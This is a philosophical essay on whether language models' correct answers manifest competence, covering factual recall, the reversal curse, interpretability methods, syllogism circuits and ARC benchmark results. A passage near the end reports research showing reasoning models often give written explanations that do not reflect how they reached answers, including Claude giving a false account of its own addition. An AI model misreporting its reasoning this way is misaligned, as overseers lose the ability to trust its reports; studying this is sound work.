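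Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. Each list was a fact about a film, with items such as an actor, a title and a director. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. These models make errors by association, such as giving a real film a director whose name followed another film in the training data. In some experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut errors by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, because it made the models more likely to produce facts they had learned well.

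### Good memory as an intellectual virtue

Virtue epistemologists count memory among the abilities that can earn credit. According to G. J. Mattey's lecture notes, Sosa's "Knowledge and Intellectual Virtue" (1985) distinguishes faculties that generate beliefs, such as perception, from faculties that transmit them, such as deduction and memory. Memory takes in a belief and later returns it, so we should judge it by how often it returns true beliefs when it has received true ones. *Memory and reflection* (2021), which builds on Sosa's theory, divides memory competence into encoding, retaining and decoding. A network encodes during training, retains the result in its weights and decodes when it is asked a question.

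Sosa also distinguishes remembering from only seeming to remember. Someone who gives a phone number they seem to remember may just be guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and if one had been right, it would have been by luck.

On Sosa's view, such errors count against a model's memory even if we call them guesses, because it is absurd to credit someone with a good memory if they often believe false memories. He also objects to defining a faculty so narrowly that it looks reliable. The range of a competence therefore can't be "the facts that the model remembers", but it could be "birthdays that appear at least ten times in the training text".

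A recalled fact can manifest a competence if reliable retention and retrieval produced the answer. Association and guessing don't manifest one, and neither does recitation that depends on a particular string of words. For example, someone who can reach a line of a song only by singing from the beginning has stored the line but can't use it to answer a question. To tell these cases apart, researchers can test what a model does with a stored fact in situations that the stored text did not cover.

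### From one wording to another

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced something very like the singer's problem in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography in one wording, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered fewer than 10% of the test questions. Accuracy rose above 95% when each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

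After varied training, a probe could read a person's details from the model's activity at the name itself. After training on one wording, the details mostly became readable only once the model had processed the sentences that came before those details in the biography. So the name alone was enough to retrieve a fact only after varied training.

Large language models can connect many descriptions to one internal representation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Beckmann and Queloz explain that if an MLP layer links the bridge feature to one for "in San Francisco", the model could use that single stored link to recall the location from any description that activates the bridge feature. They present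 this as a simplified picture because features rarely correspond to single neurons, but intervention experiments do suggest that models recall facts mainly in MLP layers.

A shared feature doesn't guarantee consistent answers, and earlier models were often inconsistent. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) tested factual recall using 328 phrasings, and BERT-large gave the same answer to two phrasings of a question only about 60% of the time. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) found that larger models knew more facts in most languages but were no more consistent between languages. A model may therefore store a fact separately in English and Hungarian, and its success in one language is weak evidence that it will succeed in the other. Today's models are much stronger,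 so these scores are mainly useful for deciding what to test.

### Inference and reversal

A person who knows that Curie was born in November can also say that she was born in an odd-numbered month. In Part 3.2 of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li tested such inferences on models that had learned invented biographies and could retrieve the details very well. The models struggled to say whether a stored number was odd or even, or which of two people had the higher number. Writing the stored facts down first largely removed this difficulty, so the limit was in using the facts rather than in remembering them. The transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on two-step questions had a similar limit because it stored a fact in one set of layers and needed it in another.

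The best-known limit is that recall can depend on the order in which a fact was learned. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Accuracy reached 96.7% in one version of the experiment when the question followed the order of the training sentence, but was close to zero when the question reversed it, for instance by asking who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For reversed questions, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

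They found the same pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often couldn't name her son. Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so they can make the inference. But they can retrieve the stored fact in only one direction, much as a telephone directory is easy to search by name but very hard to search by number.

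Later work showed that the limit depends on training. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) also trained models on text with the word order reversed but names left intact, which made them do far better on reversed questions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) had a model infer the implications of its training documents while they were in the prompt, then added those implications to the training data, which also improved reversal. A model that reasons in writing may also answer a reversed question correctly if it happens to name Tom Cruise as a candidate and then checks who his mother is.

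A model that fails on reversed questions can still have a competence, but a narrower one. Most people can say which letter follows *q* faster than which letter comes before it, and we don't conclude that they have failed to learn the alphabet. But the failure does count against any claim that the model has a general grasp of the fact, one it can use whichever way the question is asked.

### Recognising when there is nothing to recall

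A system with a good memory should also be able to tell when it has nothing stored. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model knows facts about from names it doesn't. The same features made this distinction for films, cities, songs and basketball players. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer questions about famous people. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about people who do not exist.

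Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that favours declining to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers suppressed the refusal, Claude often answered that Batkin plays chess.

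The mechanism is useful but crude. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name had suppressed the refusal even though the particular fact was missing. A correct answer about a familiar person could therefore still be a guess, so recognising a name is evidence only that recall is possible.

These features matter to the case for a competence because they apply to thousands of unrelated facts. The same mechanism can help determine whether a model answers a question about Michael Jordan and whether it answers one about Curie's birthday, even though nothing about Jordan helps it recall that birthday.

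### Removing weights that few inputs use

If a recalled fact were only a recited string, damage that stopped recitation should also stop recall. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment on OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public.

Merullo and colleagues' method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Reciting a particular passage depends on directions that matter for few other texts. Moving the weights in such a direction greatly raises the loss on that passage but hardly affects the average loss over many texts, so the direction has low average curvature. Directions that matter for many texts have higher average curvature. The researchers removed the directions with the lowest average curvature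 from parts of the MLPs in three of the model's layers, then compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

The edit impaired recall of facts from memory more than reasoning but much less than recitation, which suggests that most of the facts did not depend on the same narrowly used directions as the recited passages. Some of the contrast comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers chose which layers to edit partly by how well the edit suppressed recitation. Exact recitation of 48 tokens is also a strict test, since a single wrong token counts as failure. But the model also had to complete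 famous quotations with only eight tokens, and the share it got exactly right still fell from 99.9% to 16.1% after the edit.

Accuracy held up better on common facts than on rare ones. It barely changed for each country's largest city but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. Merullo and colleagues ranked these relations using results from a related model with different training data, so the link with frequency is approximate. The link fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding, because a fact that appears in many texts usually appears in many wordings.

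The arithmetic result makes it hard to use the edit to separate memory from reasoning. Arithmetic fell further than factual recall, although sums are systematic facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original until the last one, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it uses for little else. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A circuit that added numbers by rotation would be useless for most text, so this edit might remove it along with the memorized passages. The experiment therefore shows how widely a model uses certain weights, but we need other evidence to tell whether narrowly used weights store a list of answers or a procedure for calculating them.

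### Is a retrieval faculty only a large lookup table?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the objection that language models do not represent the world because memorization and shallow shortcuts explain everything they do. Applied to facts, the objection would be that a model that retrieves birthdays has no more competence than a table of birthdays, which has no real competence.

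Nobody can work out an unstored birthday, so a table of birthdays doesn't lack an ability in the way that a table of sums lacks the ability to add. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent a fact. By Sosa's definition, such a database seems to have a competence, though a small one, to answer its fixed list of questions, and it is hard to see why its answers would be lucky.

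The independence of a table's entries is also less damaging here. Human memories of arbitrary facts are similarly independent, since someone can forget Curie's birthday and still remember Einstein's. A good memory is one competence because the same processes store and retrieve many separate items. Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments provides the best evidence that a network has such processes. They trained models on many differently worded biographies of some invented people and only one biography of each of the others. The extra biographies also made the models much better at answering questions about the second group, although they contained no information about that group. The models had learned a way of storing facts that they could apply to other people.

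That is a form of generalization that an ordinary table lacks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare items can also help a network handle new combinations of them. Block's table of conversations, by contrast, contains only the combinations its programmers wrote down.

### Errors in the sources

A model that memorizes its training text faithfully also memorizes the mistakes in it. Kalai and colleagues note that language models repeat errors from their training data, although later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. One could object that an ability that reproduces falsehoods as readily as truths is not a competence to get facts right.

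Sosa's account of transmission partly answers this question. Suppose 95% of the statements in a text are true, and a model accurately recalls 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. About 85.5% of its answers will then be true, but its memory is 90% reliable, because the errors in the text are not errors of memory. Its memory may work perfectly when it repeats a false statement, but there is then no true answer to credit. If the statement is true, the model gets credit for retaining and retrieving the fact, but not for discovering it.

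The answer is incomplete because Sosa was describing how a mind keeps its own beliefs. A person has usually had some chance to doubt a claim before believing it, whereas a network is first exposed to the claim by the training that stores it. In this respect, a network's recall is closer to accepting what others say. If half of the training text were false, a model that recalled it perfectly would be a poor source of facts, and we might credit it with remembering the text but not with getting the facts right.

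The quality of the text is therefore one of the conditions of the competence, and one can check it without looking at the model's answers. That quality probably also varies by subject. A model might have a competence to recall the birthdays of famous scientists, because its sources mostly agree on them, but not those of medieval saints, even if it stores and retrieves both equally well.

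## Which mechanism produced a particular correct answer?

A language model that has memorized the birthplaces of thousands of writers may still get one writer's birthplace right without recalling it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that continues with "Sweden" may have recalled the fact, or it may have relied on the Swedish sound of her name.

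A high score and a known recall mechanism make it more likely that a model recalled any given answer, but whether it did depends on what happened inside the model when it produced that answer.

### Sorting answers into recall, heuristic and guess

Saynova and colleagues sorted completions from GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 by three criteria. The first was whether the model was completing a fact, rather than continuing a sentence with a word like "the". The second was whether the model was confident, which they defined as having the same answer among its top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. The third was whether a surface cue could have supplied the answer without any memory of the fact.

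The researchers checked for three such cues. The answer may overlap with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". A person's name may suggest a country. The wording of the prompt may also favour one answer regardless of the subject, which they tested by replacing the name with "he" or "she". They used the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether a model had memorized facts about that subject.

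| Class | How they chose examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular subject, confident and correct answer, no cue found | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* |
| Heuristic | Invented subject, confident answer, one kind of cue found | Hirashima Hideyoshi has a citizenship of *Japan* |
| Guess | Obscure subject, answer in the top three for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* |

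Only the recalled answers had to be correct. Nobody can check where an invented person comes from, and Sonar Kollektiv in fact originated in Berlin.

The researchers then applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of its answer. Then they restored the original activity in one part of the network at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. For recalled facts, the largest effect came from MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier researchers had identified the same place as a store of facts. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. For heuristic answers, no position stood out.

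When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three classes in roughly equal numbers, the average effect was again largest in the middle layers. A researcher who saw only the average would have concluded that the model was recalling facts, although about two-thirds of the examples didn't support that. For example, if restoring the middle layers recovered 60% of the lost probability for recalled facts and 5% for the other two classes, the average would still be about 23%.

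A sample limited to correct answers may still include some that the model reached through cues or guesses rather than recall. Earlier studies of recall used 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found a possible cue for 510 of them and classed 478 as likely recall. They couldn't check for guesses because the dataset has only one wording per fact.

A small classifier given only the tracing results distinguished the three classes and ordinary sentence completion with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%. This is promising for sorting individual answers. But the heuristic examples all had invented subjects and the recalled ones had popular subjects, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

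The method also leaves out the hardest cases. Saynova and colleagues wanted clear examples of each class, so they dropped recalled facts for which they found a cue. Lindgren would probably be dropped, since a model could both remember where she was born and associate her name with Sweden, and finding that cue doesn't show that the model used it.

### Two pathways to "basketball"

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer, and it can show several influences on the answer at once. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, describes how to make one. Researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to do nearly the same job, then trace how each part affects later parts on a single prompt. This method revealed the two parallel paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59.

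Beckmann and Queloz describe two pathways that contribute to a model's completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The first starts from "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, including basketball and football. The second starts from "Michael Jordan", strongly favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The first pathway ensures that the answer is a sport, but without the second, the choice of basketball would be close to a guess. The stored link between Jordan and basketball therefore explains why the answer is right, which makes the answer a good candidate for a manifestation of memory.

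The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. It may therefore include steps that the original model doesn't take, or omit steps that it does. Researchers need to intervene on the original model to confirm that it uses the mechanism shown in the graph.

Activation patching works on the original model, but its results depend on which prompts are compared. Suppose a researcher compares the Jordan prompt with the same prompt about an ice hockey player. The words "plays" and "sport" appear in both, so patching would reveal mainly the pathway from the name. A comparison with "Michael Jordan was born in the city of" would keep the name and reveal mainly the pathway from "sport". A researcher who made only one of these comparisons could mistake one pathway for the whole mechanism.

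### Tracing an answer to training documents

Researchers also try to identify which training documents made an answer more likely. An exact test would be to retrain the model without a document and measure how the answer's probability changes, much as in Feldman's measure of memorization. Retraining a large model for each of millions of documents is impractical, so researchers estimate the change instead.

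If the training documents that most influenced a model's answer to 49 × 7 contain 49 × 7 = 343, the model has probably memorized the product. It is more likely to have learned a method if those documents explain long multiplication with other numbers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes models' reasoning to training text that shows how to do something, as those explanations do.

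Such a finding would be good evidence about how a model acquired an ability, but only indirect evidence about how it produced a single answer. A page of worked multiplications might have strengthened a general circuit, a few heuristics and some stored products at once. The estimate would give the page's total influence on the answer without showing which of these the model used.

### When other components compensate

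The rest of a network can react when a component is removed, which complicates this seemingly more direct test. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the most likely next token, had a related effect. If they suppress that token less once the ablation has weakened it, the model's output will change less than expected from the loss of the ablated layer.

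*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for single attention heads, in Pythia-1B and other models. The researchers compared each head's direct contribution to the right token's logit with how far the logit fell when they replaced the head's activity. If a head contributes 2 but the logit falls by only 1.2 without it, other components have made up 0.8. Many heads in later layers showed some of this self-repair, but it was imperfect.

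Ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it was. An unused backup doesn't reduce the role of the circuit that produced the answer, just as Carter's demon doesn't reduce the credit due to a believer who gets it right unaided.

Two routes may also be active at once. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found redundant paths that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". If two such paths both supply "Mary" in the intact model, removing either may change little, just as it would if one were only a backup. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring what each path contributes before removing either.

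### A circuit for syllogisms

Logic is a good test of competing mechanisms because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is believable. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats" is valid if any canines exist, even though its conclusion is false. People often misjudge such arguments, and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same tendency in language models.

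Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave ten newer models syllogisms to classify as valid or invalid. Without writing out any steps, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 39% of its correct answers on the plausible arguments would have been wrong had the conclusions been implausible.

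The researchers also found a likely source of the confusion. They computed the average difference in the model's activity between judging arguments valid and judging them invalid, then did the same for judging statements true and judging them false. The two differences had similar directions, and adding or subtracting the true–false difference in certain late layers often reversed the model's judgement about validity. This shows that plausibility can decide the judgement, but not that it did so in any particular case.

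In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for the part of GPT-2 Medium that responds to an argument's form. The correct continuation of "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" is C. Early attention heads promote B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice, and a head in a middle layer suppresses B. Later heads then copy C to the end of the prompt, and C becomes more likely than B.

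On arguments written with letters, keeping this circuit and ablating all the other attention heads fully restored the model's performance. The circuit alone also largely restored performance on arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." On arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", removing the circuit still hurt performance, but the circuit alone was no longer enough to restore it.

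Kim and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the world contaminates the circuit through other heads. Beckmann and Queloz make the stronger claim that mechanisms that respond to content drown out the circuit. This ablation doesn't support the stronger claim. If the other heads had been drowning out the circuit, removing them should have improved its performance. The circuit did worse without them, which suggests that some of them were contributing to the right answer.

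There is better evidence that content has *some* effect. Replacing A with another letter in "All A are B" shouldn't affect whether C scores higher than B, and on average it didn't. Replacing the corresponding word, such as "men", in ordinary sentences reduced the right answer's lead by 0.66 logits on average, though the effect varied a lot.

The circuit is also unlikely to amount to a competence in logic. A rule that suppresses whichever term appears twice would also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", although these premises don't settle whether all A are C. Across the 15 valid argument forms that Kim and colleagues tested, the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. At best, the circuit gives the model a competence for a few of those forms.

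### The "motley mix"

Beckmann and Queloz think such cases are typical of language models, which they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some mechanisms reproduce memorized text, some follow shallow heuristics, and others carry out general procedures. They work in parallel with little central control, and the output combines their contributions. Even broad success doesn't reveal which mechanisms produced the correct answers, so Beckmann and Queloz think it justifies less trust in a model than in a person.

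They accept that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them. Language models may be able to do something similar when they write out their steps. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-32B was on average 34.8 percentage points more accurate when plausibility agreed with logic than when it didn't. Writing out steps reduced this gap to 9.6 points, and for Qwen3-14B the gap fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. The directions for validity and plausibility remained about as similar as before, so writing out steps seems to have bypassed the confusion without removing it.

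A model's motley mix of mechanisms is a good reason not to infer from its general record which mechanism produced a particular answer. That answer may still manifest a competence, because the best mechanism in the mix may have produced it.

### Four ways to be right

Suppose a model has to judge whether "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal" is valid. A circuit that responds to the argument's form and a shortcut that treats believable conclusions as valid both add to the logit for "valid". Without these two contributions, the logit for "invalid" would be 2 higher than the logit for "valid". If the conclusion were unbelievable, the shortcut would subtract the same amount from the logit for "valid".

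The table gives the lead of "valid" over "invalid" in four invented cases, ignoring self-repair. A positive number means the model answers correctly.

| Case | Circuit adds | Shortcut adds | Intact model | Without circuit | Without shortcut | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the circuit suffices | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the shortcut suffices | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
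| Either suffices | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Both are needed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

When the circuit alone is enough to produce the correct answer and the shortcut alone is not, the answer manifests whatever competence the circuit provides. The shortcut makes the correct answer's lead over the alternatives a little larger but doesn't change which answer the network gives.

When only the shortcut suffices, the answer doesn't manifest that competence, even though the circuit for the task was active and pushed toward the right answer. Like the archer's arrow that hits the target because of the second gust, the answer is right only because the conclusion happened to be believable.

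If the circuit and the shortcut would each have produced the correct answer alone, the answer is overdetermined. The usual example is two marksmen who hit a victim at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. If a shot counted as a cause of death only when the victim would have lived without it, neither shot would count, which is absurd. The circuit contributes as much here as it does when it produces the right answer alone, so I see no good reason to deny that the answer manifests the circuit's competence. The shortcut has an equal claim, but an answer can have two sources, and a bad one doesn't cancel the good one. A researcher who ablated only the circuit would find that the network still answered correctly and might wrongly conclude that the circuit had done nothing.

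The least clear case is the one in which the network needs both the circuit and the shortcut to answer correctly. The correct answer is partly due to the circuit, but the shortcut helps only by luck, because believability has nothing to do with validity. The case would be different if both contributions depended on what makes the answer correct. For example, if one heuristic finds the last digit of a sum and another finds its approximate size, neither is enough alone, but both track the sum, so their joint success can manifest a single competence to add.

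The last column shows why altered questions can't identify the mechanism either. The model fails the unbelievable version in three of the four cases, including the one where each mechanism would have sufficed on its own. The 39% of Qwen's answers that apparently depended on plausibility could therefore include some that also manifested a competence. If letters replaced the words, the shortcut would have no effect, and the circuit that adds 3 would still get the answer right.

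### The right cause in the wrong way

Even when an answer depends on a competence, it may not manifest that competence. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

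A network could answer one question correctly by using its ability to answer another. Suppose a model has to judge whether an argument's conclusion is true, but has no information about that. It correctly detects that the argument is valid, and because validity and plausibility have similar directions in its activity, this also pushes it towards answering "true". If the conclusion happens to be true, the answer is correct and depends on a real ability to recognise valid arguments, but it doesn't manifest a competence to judge whether conclusions are true. Bertolazzi and colleagues showed that such an influence is possible, since adding the validity direction to a model's activity could also reverse its judgements of truth.

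Ablation would not expose the problem, because removing the part that detects validity would change the answer. Researchers also have to find out what that part contributes and whether it is relevant to the question. Philosophers do not agree on what makes a causal chain the right kind. For a network, it helps to check whether the mechanism that produced one correct answer also produces correct answers when the coincidence is absent, in this case when valid arguments have false conclusions.

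### Does written reasoning identify the mechanism?

The reasoning that many models now write before they answer may not show which mechanism produced the answer. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason for doubt, although it gave that account after answering. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, as Olmo's written carries apparently did.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested such influence in 12 open reasoning models. They cite several 2025 papers, including one by Chua and Evans and one by Arcuschin and colleagues, as evidence that reasoning models often give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other areas. For each problem, they planted flawed reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning and compared the result with a run without it.

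The researchers counted a model's reasoning on a problem as faithful if it met two conditions. In both runs, the reasoning, explanation and answer had to support the same conclusion, or the text had to account for any change. The planted reasoning also had to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. Failures were especially common in mathematics and code. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful.

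However, some of the mathematics answers counted as unfaithful may be signs of competence. Suppose a model normally gives 180 for 12 × 15, and the planted reasoning leads to 170. If the model still answers 180, the definition counts it as unfaithful because the planted text did not change its conclusion. But we would expect a model that can multiply to resist a planted mistake.

The test also compares text only with other text, as Han and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a behavioural proxy. If a planted step changes the answer, written steps can affect what the model does next, but this doesn't show how the model produces a step on its own. A model that writes "9 × 7 = 63" on the way to 49 × 7 = 343 may have recalled the product, combined several heuristics or calculated it in some other way. The written steps can show how the model broke the problem into parts, but researchers have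 to examine its internal computations to find out how it solved each part.

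## What does success on genuinely new problems show?

If nobody has written down the answer to a question, a model cannot have stored that answer during training. Researchers get such questions by inventing puzzles and keeping them secret, or by taking problems that mathematicians have not yet solved. Success on them is strong evidence against recitation, even if nobody has examined the model's internal computations. It is weaker evidence about what the model did instead. The model may solve a new puzzle with a rule that happens to work, and a solution may depend heavily on the software around the model or come after many failed attempts that nobody reports.

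### Learning a skill on the spot

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. Vocabulary tests mainly measure crystallized ability, while tests in which people work out the next shape in an unfamiliar series mainly measure fluid ability.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a measure of something close to fluid ability in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a system by its skill at a task, because its makers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

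intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised, priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it learns from. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same level at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

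*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that doing so manifests intelligence. In Sosa's terms, Chollet describes a competence to acquire competences. A slow learner could also have this competence, so speed matters here mostly as evidence, since a system that succeeds after three examples has had little chance to find the answer by trial and error.

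### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. For example, each first grid might contain several grey shapes, and each second grid only the largest, recoloured red. The puzzles require very little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

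ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but used harder puzzles, after systems with a lot of computing power had begun to beat the original. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, measures how many actions a player needs when first playing a game, so random exploration lowers the score even if it eventually works.

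The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has recorded the following scores.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Best single model | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

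Astra has two scores on the games because ARC Prize tested it with two kinds of surrounding software. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also exceeded 97% in November. It lists Astra at 99.95%, consistent with its higher score, so the November scores probably come from the more helpful software too.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the more helpful software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. But Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while the human players received about $13 per game. Chollet's original measure of efficiency also counts priors and experience, and a model trained on much of the web has had vastly more of both than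 any player, so matching people on actions does not make it as efficient as they are in his sense.

The scored games were new to the models because ARC Prize keeps them private, but the type of game may not have been, since anyone can play 25 public examples. When Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30%, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggested that Anthropic might have trained it on similar material, though the company had not explained the gain. Such training would be legitimate, but it would narrow the conclusion we can draw from the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than intelligence. ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general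 intelligence.

Some of the November results support the objection. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in the surrounding software might explain part of the gap. Even so, a model can be good at inferring rules from a few grids and very bad at discovering rules by acting, although both look like fluid ability.

### The right answer from the wrong rule

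Suppose the largest shape is also the leftmost in every grid of the puzzle with grey shapes. A solver who keeps the leftmost shape will answer correctly without having found the intended rule, even if nobody has seen the puzzle before. The puzzle's novelty shows only that the solver had not stored the answer.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around single ideas such as "inside" or "above", and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's did, so accuracy overstated their abstract reasoning.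 When the grids came as pictures, accuracy dropped sharply, but it understated the models' reasoning because they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it.

Those models are now old, and the rule a model states is not always the rule it used. A game with several levels provides a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, a second-hand summary of ARC Prize's analysis, describes a run in which Claude Opus finished the first level of a game in 37 steps while wrongly assuming that a click teleported the character. It then failed on the second level, which required matching shapes precisely. Its success on the first level resembles the archer's shot with two gusts, because the mistaken theory happened to do no harm there.

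A player who completes nearly every level of nearly every game can't often be relying on such mistakes, because later levels expose them. The recent scores are therefore better evidence that the player is using the intended rules than a high score on single puzzles would be.

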